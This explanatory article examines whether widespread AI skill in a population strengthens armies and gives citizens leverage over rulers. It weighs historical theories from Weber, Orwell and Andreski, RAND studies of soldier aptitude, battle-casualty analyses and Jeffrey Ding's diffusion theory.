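# Population-wide AI skill, military power and the stability of regimes

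## What is the claim about AI skill and power?

The debate over AI skill and state power is about whether artificial intelligence (AI) will make rulers depend more or less on the people they govern. On one view, a state where many people can use and adapt AI will fight better than one where few can, and a ruler who depends on such people will have to keep them satisfied, which affects how stable the regime is. Others expect a few people with access to the most advanced systems to matter more than a skilled public. Rulers would then need the population less than they did in the age of mass armies, which drew on a large part of the population, usually by conscription.

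### Skill, access and expertise

Broad AI skill is the ability of a large share of a population to use, adapt and repair AI tools in ordinary work. An army with this skill would have mechanics who can retrain a drone's image-recognition software after the enemy changes its camouflage, and supply clerks who notice when a language model gets the fuel figures wrong.

Access to a model is different from skill in using it. The developers of an open-weight model publish its trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run it. A country can download such a model in an afternoon even if none of its citizens know how to use it. Conversely, a skilled public may be unable to use the frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given date, because a few people or organisations keep those models and the computing power behind them to themselves. This is called concentrated access.

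Elite expertise is the skill of the few developers who can build a frontier model. A country might have several thousand of them but very little broad skill, much as it can have fine aircraft designers but too few mechanics. The distinction matters for politics because each kind of capability gives bargaining power to different people. Concentrated access gives it to whoever controls the computers, elite expertise gives it to the developers, and only broad skill would give it to a large part of the public.

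A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, keeps improving and spreads through most of the economy. Its skill infrastructure is the schools, training and professional links that spread the ability to use it. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding's diffusion theory ties national power more to the spread of such technologies than to their invention, which is one reason to take broad AI skill seriously as a source of strength.

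### The argument, step by step

Set out in full, the argument for broad skill has five steps.

1. Broad AI skill raises military effectiveness, that is, how much fighting result a force gets from given people and equipment.
2. The state cannot get the use of that skill without willing people.
3. Those people can withhold it.
4. The ruler therefore makes concessions: money, public services or political rights in return for cooperation.
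5. The concessions change regime stability, the likelihood that a system of rule survives coups, revolts and gradual breakdown.

Citizen leverage is what citizens can obtain from a ruler because the ruler needs their effort and they can withhold it. The conclusion depends on all five steps. If each step has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold is only about 33%. If one step fails, others may still hold. For example, a state could gain a great deal on the battlefield from a skilled public and never share anything with it.

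The premise that military power depends on AI skill across the population could fail in two opposite ways. A few hundred specialists might be able to do all the adapting an army needs and send the results to everyone else as a software update. Or the tools might become so easy that untrained people use them as well as trained ones, in which case skill would no longer be scarce and people could not demand anything in return for it.

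The premise about willingness is not obvious, because states have long filled their armies by force. *The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) defines conscription as the forced recruitment of citizens for temporary service with little or no pay. The argument must therefore be that a state cannot force people to use their skills in the way it can force them to serve. This has some merit, because an officer can see whether a soldier marches but cannot so easily see whether a technician who reports that a damaged drone is beyond repair has really tried to fix it, especially if the officer could not repair it himself. But the argument depends on such work being hard to supervise, so better monitoring, possibly with AI, would weaken it.

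One discontented programmer who emigrates or works slowly does a ruler very little harm, but thousands who do so do a lot of harm, whether or not they are organised. Ingesson and colleagues distinguish two ways mass service might have won people political rights. One is a bargain, in which citizens accept compulsory service as legitimate only if they get the vote. The other is a threat, because conscription brings together large numbers of soldiers who might turn on the government. Skilled technicians fit the bargain far better than the threat. A data analyst in a depot can withhold her work but has no rifle, so it would be a mistake to assume that rulers would fear her as they once feared armed conscripts.

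Even real leverage need not produce a general concession. The ruler might pay skilled people well and change nothing for everyone else, or look for fighters who can demand less. The historian Harold James, in a 2023 commentary for Project Syndicate, observed that Vladimir Putin had waged his war in Ukraine with semi-autonomous mercenary groups, peripheral populations and prisoners, and so had asked little of people in Moscow and St Petersburg. The Israeli political sociologist Yagil Levy uses the word "convertibility" for a group's ability to turn the power it gains from military service into rights and other rewards in civilian life. He argues that convertibility depends on five variables, only one of which is the share of the population in military service. Formal models of the bargain specify when a ruler who needs soldiers does better by sharing power than by refusing.

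### Satisfied citizens, democracy and three kinds of stability

The argument supports the conclusion that rulers will satisfy the public more directly than the conclusion that they will introduce democracy. A ruler can pay people well and build hospitals without holding elections. Many of the rewards states have given soldiers had nothing to do with the vote. Ingesson and colleagues mention pensions for veterans of the American Civil War, the G.I. Bill after the Second World War, and the higher taxes on the rich that, on one account, governments imposed to make up for soldiers' sacrifices in both world wars. Citizens of a democracy can also be deeply dissatisfied. Nor does extending the vote necessarily make a country democratic, since a king may let poorer men vote for a parliament but still choose the ministers himself. This is why Ingesson and colleagues test extensions of the suffrage,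 transitions to democracy and coups against democracies as separate outcomes.

"Stability" can mean three things. Strictly, regime stability means that the type of regime doesn't change, so an autocracy stays an autocracy and a democracy stays a democracy. People also call a country stable when the same ruler stays in office, or when it avoids violent upheaval. Countries are often stable in one of these senses but not another. An election that the government loses removes the ruler but doesn't change the type of regime, and the same may be true of a palace coup in a dictatorship. A ruler can end the old regime without bloodshed by negotiating a transition. Rulers may also keep both their office and their regime by ordering troops to massacre protesters.

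Concessions can therefore push the three in different directions. Giving soldiers the vote might prevent a revolution because it ends the autocracy. Anyone who says that a population skilled in AI "stabilises" a state needs to specify what stays in place.

Rulers do not always want the most effective army they could have. Measures that protect a ruler from the army, known as coup-proofing, often make the army less effective. A ruler who fears his own officers more than the neighbouring state may give up some military capability to avoid having a large body of capable, self-reliant technicians.

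### The engineer and the executive

In the rival argument, access to AI is concentrated. If the most capable models and the computing power behind them decide wars, the few people who control them hold what the ruler needs. Machines do much of the work that soldiers, police and taxpayers used to do, so the rest of the population has little of value left to withhold. The ruler has less reason to offer benefits in exchange for its cooperation, and his survival comes to depend on the loyalty of a small circle and on the means of repression.

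*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong written during wars in Ukraine and Iran, states this view briefly. It suggests that states may become able to produce weapons whether or not they are popular, that robot soldiers may follow orders human soldiers would balk at, and that finding and destroying dissenters may become relatively cheap. Governments could then ignore mass protests. The post makes an exception for individual hackers and saboteurs, who could still disrupt large systems. Skilled individuals would keep some power to do damage, but a ruler may prefer to respond with surveillance rather than concessions.

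A commenter under the post argued that the quality of ordinary lives will depend on whether the dominant military unit is a young middle-class engineer with an FPV drone (a small aircraft steered through an onboard camera) or an AI executive with a frontier model worth billions of dollars. If it is the engineer, the most effective nations will be those that inspire hope and patriotism in the class of young men who can do demanding, decentralised work at the front. If it is the executive, the advantage will go to nations that reorganise themselves around tens or hundreds of powerful technology figures, who in turn motivate between a thousand and a hundred thousand exceptional engineers. Everyone else then becomes at best a source of legitimacy, under constant surveillance and manipulation.

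The comment offers no evidence for either future, but it makes the disagreement concrete and shows gaps in both sides' arguments. The engineer belongs to a class that the commenter calls large but selective, so a ruler might satisfy that class and neglect the rest of the country. Flying and repairing a drone is also not yet AI skill, although the two may grow together. With the executive, the ruler still depends on people, but only on a group small enough to pay very well or watch closely, and also small enough to conspire.

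Other participants had a different objection to the rival argument. One said that an army able to win battles may still be unable to hold a country, and that robots are no better than riflemen at persuading a conquered or rebellious people that their government is legitimate. Without that legitimacy, insurgents can deny the ruler most of what the territory produces. A defender of the post answered that a ruler who wants only mines and raw materials can secure them with machines, without legitimacy. The critic replied that no number of robots could do this against a truly hostile population unless the ruler was willing to kill or displace it. Much of the rival argument therefore depends on whether rulers would be willing to use such measures, rather than on AI itself.

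### Older versions of the quarrel

The idea that military need widens political rights is ancient. Aristotle wrote in the *Politics*, in a passage reproduced on a University of Oregon page, that Greek states admitted more people to political rights as their infantry grew stronger. The German sociologist Max Weber wrote in *General Economic History* that "the basis of democratization is everywhere purely military in character." He had in mind disciplined infantry, namely the hoplites (heavily armed foot soldiers) of the Greek cities and the guild armies of the medieval ones. In his account, once disciplined ranks had proved superior to aristocratic heroes, the community needed the cooperation of ordinary men, so it armed them, and they gained political power as a result. According to *Max Weber, the Rise of the Polis, and the “Hoplite Revolution” Theory* (2023), later historians of Greece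 built a standard account of the city-state on much the same idea, apparently without knowing that Weber had already proposed it.

Weber was more guarded in an essay on discipline in *From Max Weber* (Weber, 1946), where he called its political effects "ambiguous". Discipline had gone with kingship among the Zulus, aristocracy in Sparta and democracy in Athens, where the discipline was naval. He also defined discipline as the exact execution of orders with all personal criticism suspended. This begins to weaken the parallel with AI, because Weber's infantryman was valuable for doing as he was told along with everyone else, while the engineer with the drone is valuable for his initiative. If anything, this difference strengthens the case that the state needs willing people, but it also means we cannot simply assume that skilled technicians will affect politics as drilled infantry did.

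Weber treated the choice of weapon as a result of discipline, but George Orwell started from the weapon itself. In *You and the Atom Bomb*, written in October 1945, about ten weeks after Hiroshima, he asked how difficult the new bomb was to manufacture. He proposed that, with exceptions, ages tend towards despotism when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and the common people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He classed tanks, battleships and bombing planes as tyrannical weapons, and muskets, rifles, long-bows and hand-grenades as democratic ones, at least until someone found a way to counter them.

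AI doesn't fit clearly on either side of Orwell's line. Training a frontier model is like building a battleship, but a copy of an open-weight model costs almost nothing, and the cheap drone that carries it is more like a rifle. Even so, the copy exists only because someone who could afford to train the original chose to publish it. Orwell's rule also fits some of history poorly. One commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that longbowmen, pikemen and gunpowder had been challenging mounted cavalry since about 1200, and convincingly by about 1500, and asked where the democracy was. Weber could have pointed to the guild cities and the Swiss, though he noted that the Swiss also ruled over subject populations. Cheap weapons seem at most to make it possible for power to be shared.

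Stanisław Andreski, a sociologist who built on Weber, shifted attention from weapons to the number of people involved in war. His *Military Organization and Society* (1954) includes the military participation ratio, the share of a population that a state uses in war. In his account, a high ratio spreads power and tends to reduce inequality. According to a History News Network summary, *Stanislav Andreski* (2005), he held that military organisation shapes society mainly by distributing the ability to use violence. He was not hopeful about the result. He foresaw armies that mobilised broad sections of the population under strict subordination, along with more concentrated political units and more social stratification, so broad participation would not by itself guarantee a wider spread of power or less inequality. His ratio also counts people regardless of skill. A small army that relied on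 skilled civilians in workshops across the country would have a low ratio, although its ruler might depend on the public a good deal.

### Why the evidence comes link by link

Few studies test the whole chain from broad AI skill to regime stability. In 2018, Ingesson and colleagues could find only one earlier quantitative study of even the older, simpler claim that conscription promotes democracy. Their data on conscript armies, from the early nineteenth century to about 2000, are relevant to concessions and coups but don't cover AI. Research on education and battlefield performance is relevant to the military premise, and the war in Ukraine shows drones and software in use, but neither can show what a ruler will later give up in return. Joining these findings requires assuming that a state's need for technicians who think for themselves will affect its politics in roughly the way its need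 for obedient infantry once did.

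## Do better-educated populations field better armies?

The first step of the argument, that a skilled population makes for an effective army, is much older than AI. Researchers have compared soldiers' test scores with how well they shoot, defend against aircraft or set up a radio link. They have also used casualty records from twentieth-century battles to test whether countries with more schooling fight better. The evidence is much firmer for soldiers and their crews than for countries.

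### Tank crews, missile operators and signallers

Recruits to the US armed forces take the Armed Forces Qualification Test (AFQT), which covers verbal and mathematical ability. The services sort the scores into categories I, II, IIIA, IIIB and IV, from highest to lowest. They call a recruit high-quality if he has a high-school diploma and scores in the top half (category IIIA or above).

Between January and June 1984, US tank crews fired a standard gunnery course at the Seventh Army Training Center. Barry Scribner and three co-authors compared the crews' 1,131 firing scores with the Armed Forces Qualification Test results of each tank's commander and gunner. Jennifer Kavanagh's *Determinants of Productivity for Military Personnel* (2005), a review for the US defence department by the non-profit research organisation RAND, reports that having a gunner at the 60th percentile on the test rather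 than the 20th was associated with a 34% higher crew score. The same difference in the commander's result was associated with a 20.3% higher score.

The coefficients in the review's appendix imply somewhat smaller gains. In Scribner's model, a crew's score rises with the gunner's percentile raised to the power 0.205 and the commander's raised to the power 0.149. Tripling the gunner's percentile therefore multiplies the score by about 1.25, and tripling the commander's multiplies it by about 1.18. The two effects multiply, so a crew with both men at the 60th percentile would score about 48% higher than a crew with both at the 20th.

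Orvis, Childress and Polich (1992), in *Effect of Personnel Quality on the Performance of Patriot Air Defense System Operators*, tested 315 soldiers in simulated air battles using the Patriot, which shoots down aircraft and missiles. Of these soldiers, 218 served in operational units and 97 were students on the training course. On a 100-point scale, the predicted score for surviving the battle fell from 68 for soldiers in aptitude category I, the highest, to 26 for those in category IV. The predicted gap was smaller for kills and missile use. Operators in category I would destroy 53 of a possible 78 hostile targets, using 20 missiles for every ten correct kills, while those in category IV would destroy 42, using 24 missiles for every ten. In the battalion-level scenario, aptitude made no clear difference to protecting assets or saving missiles.

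In a 1992 study that RAND also reviews, John Winkler, Judith Fernandez and Michael Polich asked teams of three soldiers to get a communication system working within a time limit. Eighty-four teams came from active-duty signal battalions, and 240 had just finished their training course. A battalion team had a 63% chance of success if its average AFQT score was in the middle of category IIIA, but only 47% if it was in the middle of IIIB. Each additional high-scoring member raised the chance by about 8 percentage points, so teams benefited from having more than one.

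A difference of 16 percentage points may not sound decisive, but it grows when several teams depend on one another. Suppose a message has to pass through three stations, and all three teams must get their equipment working. If the teams succeed or fail independently, the chances of a complete link are:

- 0.63 × 0.63 × 0.63 ≈ 25% with the stronger teams
- 0.47 × 0.47 × 0.47 ≈ 10% with the weaker teams

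Each team in the stronger group is about a third more likely to succeed than one in the weaker group, but the stronger group is almost two and a half times as likely to complete the whole chain. The size of the advantage depends on the task. If the army needed only one of the three teams to succeed, the stronger group would succeed 95% of the time and the weaker group 85%.

By the same arithmetic, a few experts may not make up for weaker teams when every team must succeed. Teams in category I had an 89% chance of success, compared with 29% for teams in category IV. Two category I teams and one category IV team would complete the three-station link about 23% of the time, slightly less often than three category IIIA teams, even though the mixed group has a much higher average test score. Broad skill is most valuable where an army cannot get round this problem by keeping spare teams or giving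 the weakest team a less important job.

### Could training or experience replace aptitude?

Experience could make up for lower aptitude to a considerable extent. Battalion teams in category IIIB had a 47% chance of success, compared with 40% for new graduates in the higher category IIIA, so time in a unit was worth roughly one category. Orvis and colleagues found a similar trade-off among Patriot operators, for whom moving up one category was worth at least as much as another year of experience. Experience mattered less in tank gunnery, where Scribner's figures imply that tripling a gunner's months on the tank would raise the crew's score by less than 3%.

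Better teaching can also narrow the gap. Fernandez analysed how well 187 signal teams found faults in a communication system, including one group that had followed a different syllabus. By her coefficients, the better syllabus improved performance about as much as 22 extra points on the team's average AFQT score would, which is more than the distance between the midpoints of categories IIIB and IIIA. Skilled people also benefit from practice. Colin Hammon and Stanley Horowitz estimated that cutting naval pilots' career training hours by a tenth would raise the share of unsatisfactory carrier landings from 14% to 24%.

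Experience does not always close the performance gap between people of higher and lower aptitude, and it may widen it. In one Air Force specialty, first-year airmen who scored in the top half on the AFQT averaged 42.1 points on a hands-on test, and the rest averaged 39.3. Among airmen with more than three years' service, the averages were 57.1 and 49.0. But in another specialty, the low scorers were ahead among airmen with that much service.

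Training also takes time, and broader skills take longer to teach. Craig Moore and two colleagues studied maintenance on a base with 72 aircraft. If the base merged ten narrow maintenance specialties into three broad ones, it could do the same work with 27% fewer people, but the average training time would rise from 50 days to 300. Experienced soldiers who teach recruits are also unavailable for other duties. An army whose recruits already know how to diagnose a faulty machine saves some of that training time.

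If an army can turn ordinary recruits into competent operators within a year or so, its ruler doesn't need a highly skilled population, as long as he has instructors and enough warning of the war. Citizens' existing skills would then give them less leverage over him. But a technician with 300 days of training is expensive to replace, so she may gain bargaining power that she did not have as a recruit.

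AFQT scores are not the same as education, either. Schooling probably raises them, given what the test covers, but RAND treats them as a measure of innate ability. Winkler and his co-authors also counted the high-school graduates in each team and found that, after allowing for test scores, the number of graduates made no detectable difference to whether a team got the system working. A government that keeps children in school longer without improving what they can do might gain little on the battlefield.

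All these soldiers served in the same country's forces, and most of the research describes the US military of the 1980s. Simulators can also miss the mistakes that matter most in war. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot units opened fire in 11 engagements. In nine they successfully engaged ballistic missiles, but in the other two they shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The Army's board of inquiry called for a reexamination of how much expertise operators of such systems need.

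Horowitz, Roberts and Pechacek complain in *Understanding and Managing Military Personnel Quality* that fifty years of work on recruitment have taught researchers little about which personal attributes lead to superior performance. That seems too pessimistic about narrow technical tasks, on which the AFQT results mostly agree. It is fairer about initiative or judgement under fire, which a gunnery score hardly measures.

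### From crews to countries

Bad leadership can waste excellent recruits, so success among individual crews does not guarantee a better army. Testing this requires a measure of how well whole armies fight. Political scientists came to this subject by asking why democracies win a larger share of their wars than other states do. One explanation is that elected leaders avoid wars they expect to lose. Another is that democratic soldiers show more initiative and fight harder for a government they support.

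Biddle and Long (2004), in *Democracy and Military Effectiveness*, asked whether other traits of democratic countries might account for their success in battle. Of the 381 battles since 1900 in a dataset compiled for the US Army, 223 had records complete enough for them to analyze. They measured effectiveness by the loss-exchange ratio, the attacker's casualties divided by the defender's, so a lower ratio is better for the attacker. For example, an attacker that suffers 500 casualties and inflicts 1,000 has a ratio of 0.5.

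Human capital means the skills, health and education of the population an army draws its soldiers from. Biddle and Long measured it by years of primary and secondary schooling per head, expressed as the attacker's share of the two sides' total, so 0.5 means equal schooling. They measured relations between soldiers and civilian leaders by comparing the number of coups on each side in the five years before the war, and culture by each country's main religion.

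When the analysis included only regime type and the quantities of troops and weapons, more democratic attackers had better loss ratios. When it also included schooling, coups and culture, the more democratic of two otherwise similar countries did worse. The result reversed because the democracies in the data also tended to have more schooling, fewer recent coups and Western cultures, and the benefits of these had appeared to come from democracy.

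The reversal does not show that democracy is bad for armies, because democracy could still help them overall by improving schools and keeping officers out of politics. If wealth and political calm instead come first and make democracy possible, the benefit is due to them. Biddle and Long leave open which is the case. Desch (2002), in *Democracy and Victory*, had already argued that regime type hardly matters. A later study of battle losses in multilateral wars between 1816 and 1990 also found no advantage for democracies.

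Schooling had a moderate effect. If an attacker's share of the two sides' combined schooling rose from 0.5 to 0.6, its people would have one and a half times as much schooling as the defender's. Assuming Biddle and Long used natural logarithms, as is usual, the attacker would then suffer about 11% fewer casualties for each one it inflicted. Coups had a larger effect. An attacker with more recent coups than its opponent suffered about 50% more casualties, perhaps because of coup-proofing, such as promoting officers for loyalty rather than ability.

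The schooling result depends heavily on the variables for culture, though. When Biddle and Long removed them, the estimated effect of schooling shrank by almost nine-tenths and was no longer statistically significant. Those variables are hard to interpret. One of the two most influential covers only American attacks on Japanese and North Korean forces, and the other only Israel's battles with Arab opponents, so both may reflect almost anything that set those countries apart, including money.

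### Is it skill or wealth?

Rich countries usually have more schooling and better tanks than poor ones. Beckley (2010), in *Economic Development and Military Effectiveness*, therefore added income per head to the analysis of the same 223 battles. The table shows the results as the list of explanations grew. A negative number means the trait went with fewer losses for the attacker relative to the defender, and an asterisk marks statistical significance.

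| Trait of the attacker | Regime type, troops and weapons only (Biddle and Long) | With schooling, coups and culture (Biddle and Long) | With income per head as well (Beckley) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of democracy score | −0.22* | +0.36* | +0.72* |
| Share of schooling | | −1.13* | −0.26 |
| More recent coups than the defender | | +0.40* | +0.48* |
| Share of income per head | | | −1.89* |
| Variation in loss ratios explained | 4% | 42% | 46% |

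When the model includes income, raising the attacker's share of schooling from 0.5 to 0.6 would reduce its relative losses by less than 3%, while the same rise in its share of income would reduce them by about 17%. Beckley concludes that education has no meaningful influence independent of economic development.

That claim is stronger than Beckley's numbers support. The margin of error around his estimate for schooling runs from about −1.2 to +0.7, which includes Biddle and Long's original figure, so the battles are consistent both with schooling having no separate effect and with its mattering as much as Biddle and Long thought. His result for income also has a weakness. When he replaced income with energy use or steel production per head, neither was significant once he included culture, and the two influential cultural variables became significant again.

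Beckley doesn't deny that skill wins battles, but he argues that wealth provides both better equipment and more capable people. He illustrates the advantage in equipment with the 1991 Gulf War, in which American tank rounds could penetrate Iraqi T-72s from up to 3,700 metres, while Iraqi rounds fired from within 500 metres often failed to damage American tanks. Equipment also affects skill. Soviet T-62 tank engines reportedly wore out after 500 hours or less, so the army brought its weapons out only once or twice a year for special exercises, and crews had less chance to practise. Poor countries that buy modern aircraft may have no technicians to keep them flying.

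Income may be a better measure of practical skill than years of schooling. In the data, a year in a bad school counts the same as a year in a good one, and apprenticeships and work experience, such as ten years of repairing lorries, are left out. If rich countries have more competent mechanics and managers than their school years suggest, controlling for income will reduce the estimated effect of schooling even where skill won the battle. Biddle and Long argue that errors in their data only make real effects harder to find. This is true of random errors in casualty figures, but the effect of a poorly measured explanatory variable, such as schooling, can be wrongly attributed to a more accurate variable correlated with it.

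The casualty figures have also contained errors. In 1984, reviewers checked 159 values in an early version of the dataset and judged 67% of them wrong. The Army made corrections, but Biddle and Long later checked 33 values and had to correct six that were off by at least 20%.

The data cover too few wars, so adding more battles of the same sort would not help much. The 381 battles come from 18 of the twentieth century's 46 interstate wars, and 85% of the battles involve the United States, Germany or Israel. A country's schooling and income barely change while it is fighting, so further battles between the same two opponents add little information. Beckley added a separate variable for each pair of opponents to account for anything else particular to that pair. This brought the number of variables to 64, and none of the results was significant.

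Loss ratios also leave out some ways schooling might help a state at war. A literate population may make it easier to raise and organise a large army, which can win despite losing more men than its enemy. We also can't infer from years of schooling which AI skills would matter, since no soldiers in these battles retrained software at the front.

It matters to a ruler whether skill or wealth wins battles. If national income helps by paying for better tanks, a ruler with oil or a rich ally can buy them and ask little of his people. If it helps because rich countries are full of capable workers, he has to keep those workers cooperative. Beckley found that military spending per soldier made no significant difference once he had allowed for income and the other variables, which counts somewhat against the idea that money alone is enough. He gives the example of Fascist Italy, which spent more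 on defence in the mid-1930s than Britain, France or the United States, but entered the Second World War with 3.5-ton tanks against Allied tanks of 20 tons. He says Italy lacked industry and technology, but does not discuss whether its people had enough schooling.

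## Which AI skills does an army need, and how widely?

Years of schooling and income per head are crude guides to how well an army could use AI. Few soldiers need to build AI models, but many may need to operate them. The skills of the wider public may matter a great deal or hardly at all. Jeffrey Ding makes the fullest case for broad skill in his work on earlier technologies, but he mainly means engineers, a far smaller group than the whole population.

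### Why wide use may matter more than invention

In the 1980s, American policymakers feared that Japan would overtake the United States because it dominated consumer electronics and semiconductors, as Wellisz (2024) recalls in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. The fear made sense under what Ding calls the leading-sector theory, which holds that a country rises by monopolising innovation in a new and fast-growing industry. Ding disagrees, and his diffusion theory ties success to how widely the technology is used across the economy.

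His argument depends on a long delay between an invention and its main benefits. *Engines of Power*, a 2021 paper by Ding and the political scientist Allan Dafoe, describes this delay in the case of electricity. A factory owner who only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saved very little energy. The steam engine had driven every machine through one system of shafts and belts, and the large gains came only when owners gave each machine its own motor and reorganised production around the change. Industry had its first dynamo in the 1870s, but the paper dates electricity's full effect on manufacturing productivity to the 1920s. Electric motors provided just under 5% of the horsepower installed in American factories in 1899 and 55% in 1919.

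Thousands of workplaces had to be redesigned, and there were never enough inventors to do it. This is why Ding stresses skill infrastructure, which turns what a few people have learned by experience into routines that many less gifted people can learn. Mechanics' institutes did this through evening lectures during the First Industrial Revolution, and universities did it through computer science degrees in the computer age. A country that trains engineers widely can adapt a new technology to more industries, so its productivity rises across the economy and it may overtake its rivals.

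The roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) summarises the book's historical cases. In Britain, trade associations supported a large class of mechanical and civil engineers and connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs, which helped mechanisation spread. In the late nineteenth century, Germany had the leading chemists, but the United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through its factories and became the more productive economy.

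Japan is the most useful case because the leading-sector theory predicted the wrong result there. Japanese firms led in several new electronics industries, yet the productivity boom of the 1990s came in the United States. *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, another review, from the Foundation for American Innovation, reports Ding's explanation that American employers used computers more widely and could draw on a broad supply of software engineers and computer scientists.

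In an interview with ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, Ding said he was asking the narrower question of how, if technology was the main cause of Britain's rise, the advances of the First Industrial Revolution produced it. He does not claim to explain fully why countries rise.

### What the reviewers disputed

David Kang, a contributor to the roundtable, doubts that Japan could ever have caught up. Its population was much smaller than America's, and its governments avoided needed economic reforms, so the economy grew by less than 1% a year between 1990 and 2019. Ding replied that Japan had about half as many people as the United States, and that in the early 1990s its output per head peaked at around 85% of the American level while its total output reached 71%. These two figures must be based on different measures of output, because half as many people at 85% of American output per head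 would produce only about 43% of the American total. Kang is probably right that size limited Japan's power, but size does not explain why output per head stopped catching up. Poor diffusion or the lack of reform might explain that.

Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen object that Ding doesn't specify in advance which institutions make up good skill infrastructure, so he risks inferring their quality from the success he wants to explain. Ding concedes that the form of these institutions has varied from one industrial revolution to the next and that only their function has stayed the same. This makes the theory hard for a government to apply when choosing between, say, more AI degrees and short courses for mechanics.

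Daniel Drezner objects that the theory leaves out politics. Someone has to pay for training that may take decades to produce results, and some groups lose when a new technology spreads. Ding accepts that this needs more research and says one obstacle is that the benefits of wide diffusion go to scattered groups, while a policy that favours one leading industry benefits a smaller and less varied set. A ruler who depends on a few powerful supporters might therefore spend too little on building broad skill, even if doing so would strengthen his army.

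### How armies adopted electricity

Ding and Dafoe apply the theory to armed forces. They expect a general-purpose technology to improve many military tasks and strengthen the industry that supplies the army, but only after a long delay. Because most of the engineers and uses are civilian, armies that can draw on a strong civilian industry in the technology should benefit most. They call this the industrial dependency hypothesis.

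Electricity gave armed forces searchlights, telephones, radio and electrical gun controls, not the rays that popular writers around 1900 imagined would destroy whole armies. Even Bradley Fiske, an officer and inventor who did much to electrify the US Navy, wrote in 1904 that radio had no military use. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888 and the British fleet had wireless telegraphy by 1900, but the German air force did not have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938.

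The new equipment changed the kind of people that armed forces needed. In 1899, Congress merged the US Navy's engineers with its other officers, on the principle that every naval officer should be something of an engineer. Fiske complained that the men who became proficient in electricity left for colleges and private companies. In 1942, Britain created the Royal Electrical and Mechanical Engineers to maintain and repair equipment. By May 1945 the corps had 158,000 officers and men, about one in twenty of an army of nearly three million. Many of them repaired vehicles, so the share of the army that needed electrical skill was smaller.

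Russia, by contrast, had only isolated groups of electrical experts and imported its high-voltage transformers and measuring instruments. Its school for electric mines was good enough for Japan to send a delegation there in 1877, and its forces jammed Japanese radio signals in 1904. But at the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. The Germans could read detailed Russian marching orders and took 100,000 prisoners.

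Russia was poorer than Britain in most respects, but Ding and Dafoe conclude that neither general backwardness nor military conservatism can explain why it did so much worse with electricity. They base this on a comparison of the two countries' submarines, a technology with few civilian uses. Russia had 18 of them before the war, some as good as any in the world.

The comparison is suggestive but not conclusive. Money may explain both results, since a poor country can spend enough on 18 boats to make them excellent and still be unable to afford telephones for every regiment. Submarines also used electric propulsion, and Russia's depended on German engines, so they are an imperfect test of what a navy can do without an electrical industry. The comparison is better evidence that a small trained corps was enough for a narrow technology. It is still disputed whether AI will be more like the submarine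 or the telephone.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in 2010 that whether an armed force adopts an innovation depends instead on how much the innovation costs and how far the force must reorganise to use it. Either a lack of money or officers' unwillingness to reorganise can be enough to prevent adoption. In this theory, known as adoption-capacity theory, general skill in the population matters only indirectly.

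Some of Ding and Dafoe's own evidence fits this theory well. The United States had a strong electrical industry, and its navy could have begun using radio in 1899. The navy took about fifteen years to adopt it fully because senior officers saw radio as a threat to their authority. Captains had been their own masters at sea, and radio let officials on land give them orders. More civilian electricians would not have solved that problem. Ding and Dafoe reply that money and organisation affect whether an army adopts a particular device, while the industrial base affects all the devices that depend on electricity. Both explanations can be true, but an army with plenty of skilled people may still fail to use them well.

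Horowitz and Ding also disagree about how fast military AI will spread. In 2018, Horowitz suggested that if commercial firms kept leading the field and military algorithms stayed similar to civilian ones, AI might spread quickly to many armies and narrow the gaps between them. He added that the cost of computing or a need for secret military research could prevent this. Ding and Dafoe answer that owning one dynamo does not electrify an army, and downloading an open-weight model likewise does not spread AI through one.

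### Builders, integrators, operators and judges

Ding and Dafoe conclude that a wide base of AI engineers will matter more to armies than star researchers. This does not mean that the whole population needs AI skill, as a breakdown of the work by role shows.

| Role | Example | Who needs the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Building models | Training a system to recognise vehicles in aerial photographs | A few specialists, who may work for a company or an ally |
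| Integrating models | Connecting that system to a unit's cameras, maps and radios | A corps of engineers, with civilian firms to draw on |
| Operating and repairing systems | Finding out why one camera has begun to give false readings | Trained soldiers in most units |
| Judging outputs | Deciding whether an identification is reliable enough to act on | Everyone with authority to act on the advice |

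An army can rely on a few people to build AI models because a finished model is easy to copy. Integrating the models takes more people, since each service has different equipment and a solution that works for a supply depot may be useless on a ship. But an army can still write the software once for all units with the same equipment.

Operation and repair probably require the most people. Victor Seow, a historian who took part in the roundtable on Ding's book, illustrates the importance of maintenance with a story by the Russian writer Nikolai Leskov. One of the Russian craftsmen who fitted tiny horseshoes to a mechanical flea later learns that Russian soldiers are ruining their muskets by cleaning them with brick dust, but he dies before the warning reaches the Tsar. Seow argues that a country's power depends on how well it maintains its equipment and on whether what its people learn reaches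 those who can use it. A state could buy excellent AI and still lose much of the benefit if technicians could not keep it working or were afraid to report its faults.

None of these roles requires the whole population to be skilled. A skilled public would be useful mainly as a pool of recruits. Suppose an army of a million needs 50,000 AI technicians, the same proportion as Britain's electrical and mechanical engineers in 1945. If 20% of its soldiers already have suitable skills, it can choose the best quarter of them. If only 2% do, it has 20,000 and must train the other 30,000 from scratch. Broad skill would be most valuable in a large, long war, if the army lost trained people faster than it could replace them. An army that stays small can recruit the few technicians it needs from an otherwise unskilled country.

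Judgement is harder to assign to one group. *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) argues that AI makes people more important in war. According to Georgia Tech, where Lindsay works, the argument is based on dividing a decision into four parts: data about a situation, a prediction from those data, a judgement about what to do given goals and values, and an action. Machine learning makes prediction cheaper, and on this view that makes good data and clear judgement more valuable, just as cheap printers increase the demand for paper.

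An air-defence system might predict that an approaching aircraft is 90% likely to be hostile. The aircraft could also be an airliner, so whether 90% is enough to fire depends on how the commander weighs the lives of its passengers against those of his own troops. A better model can move the estimate closer to 100% or zero, but it can't determine whether to fire unless someone has specified how to weigh those lives.

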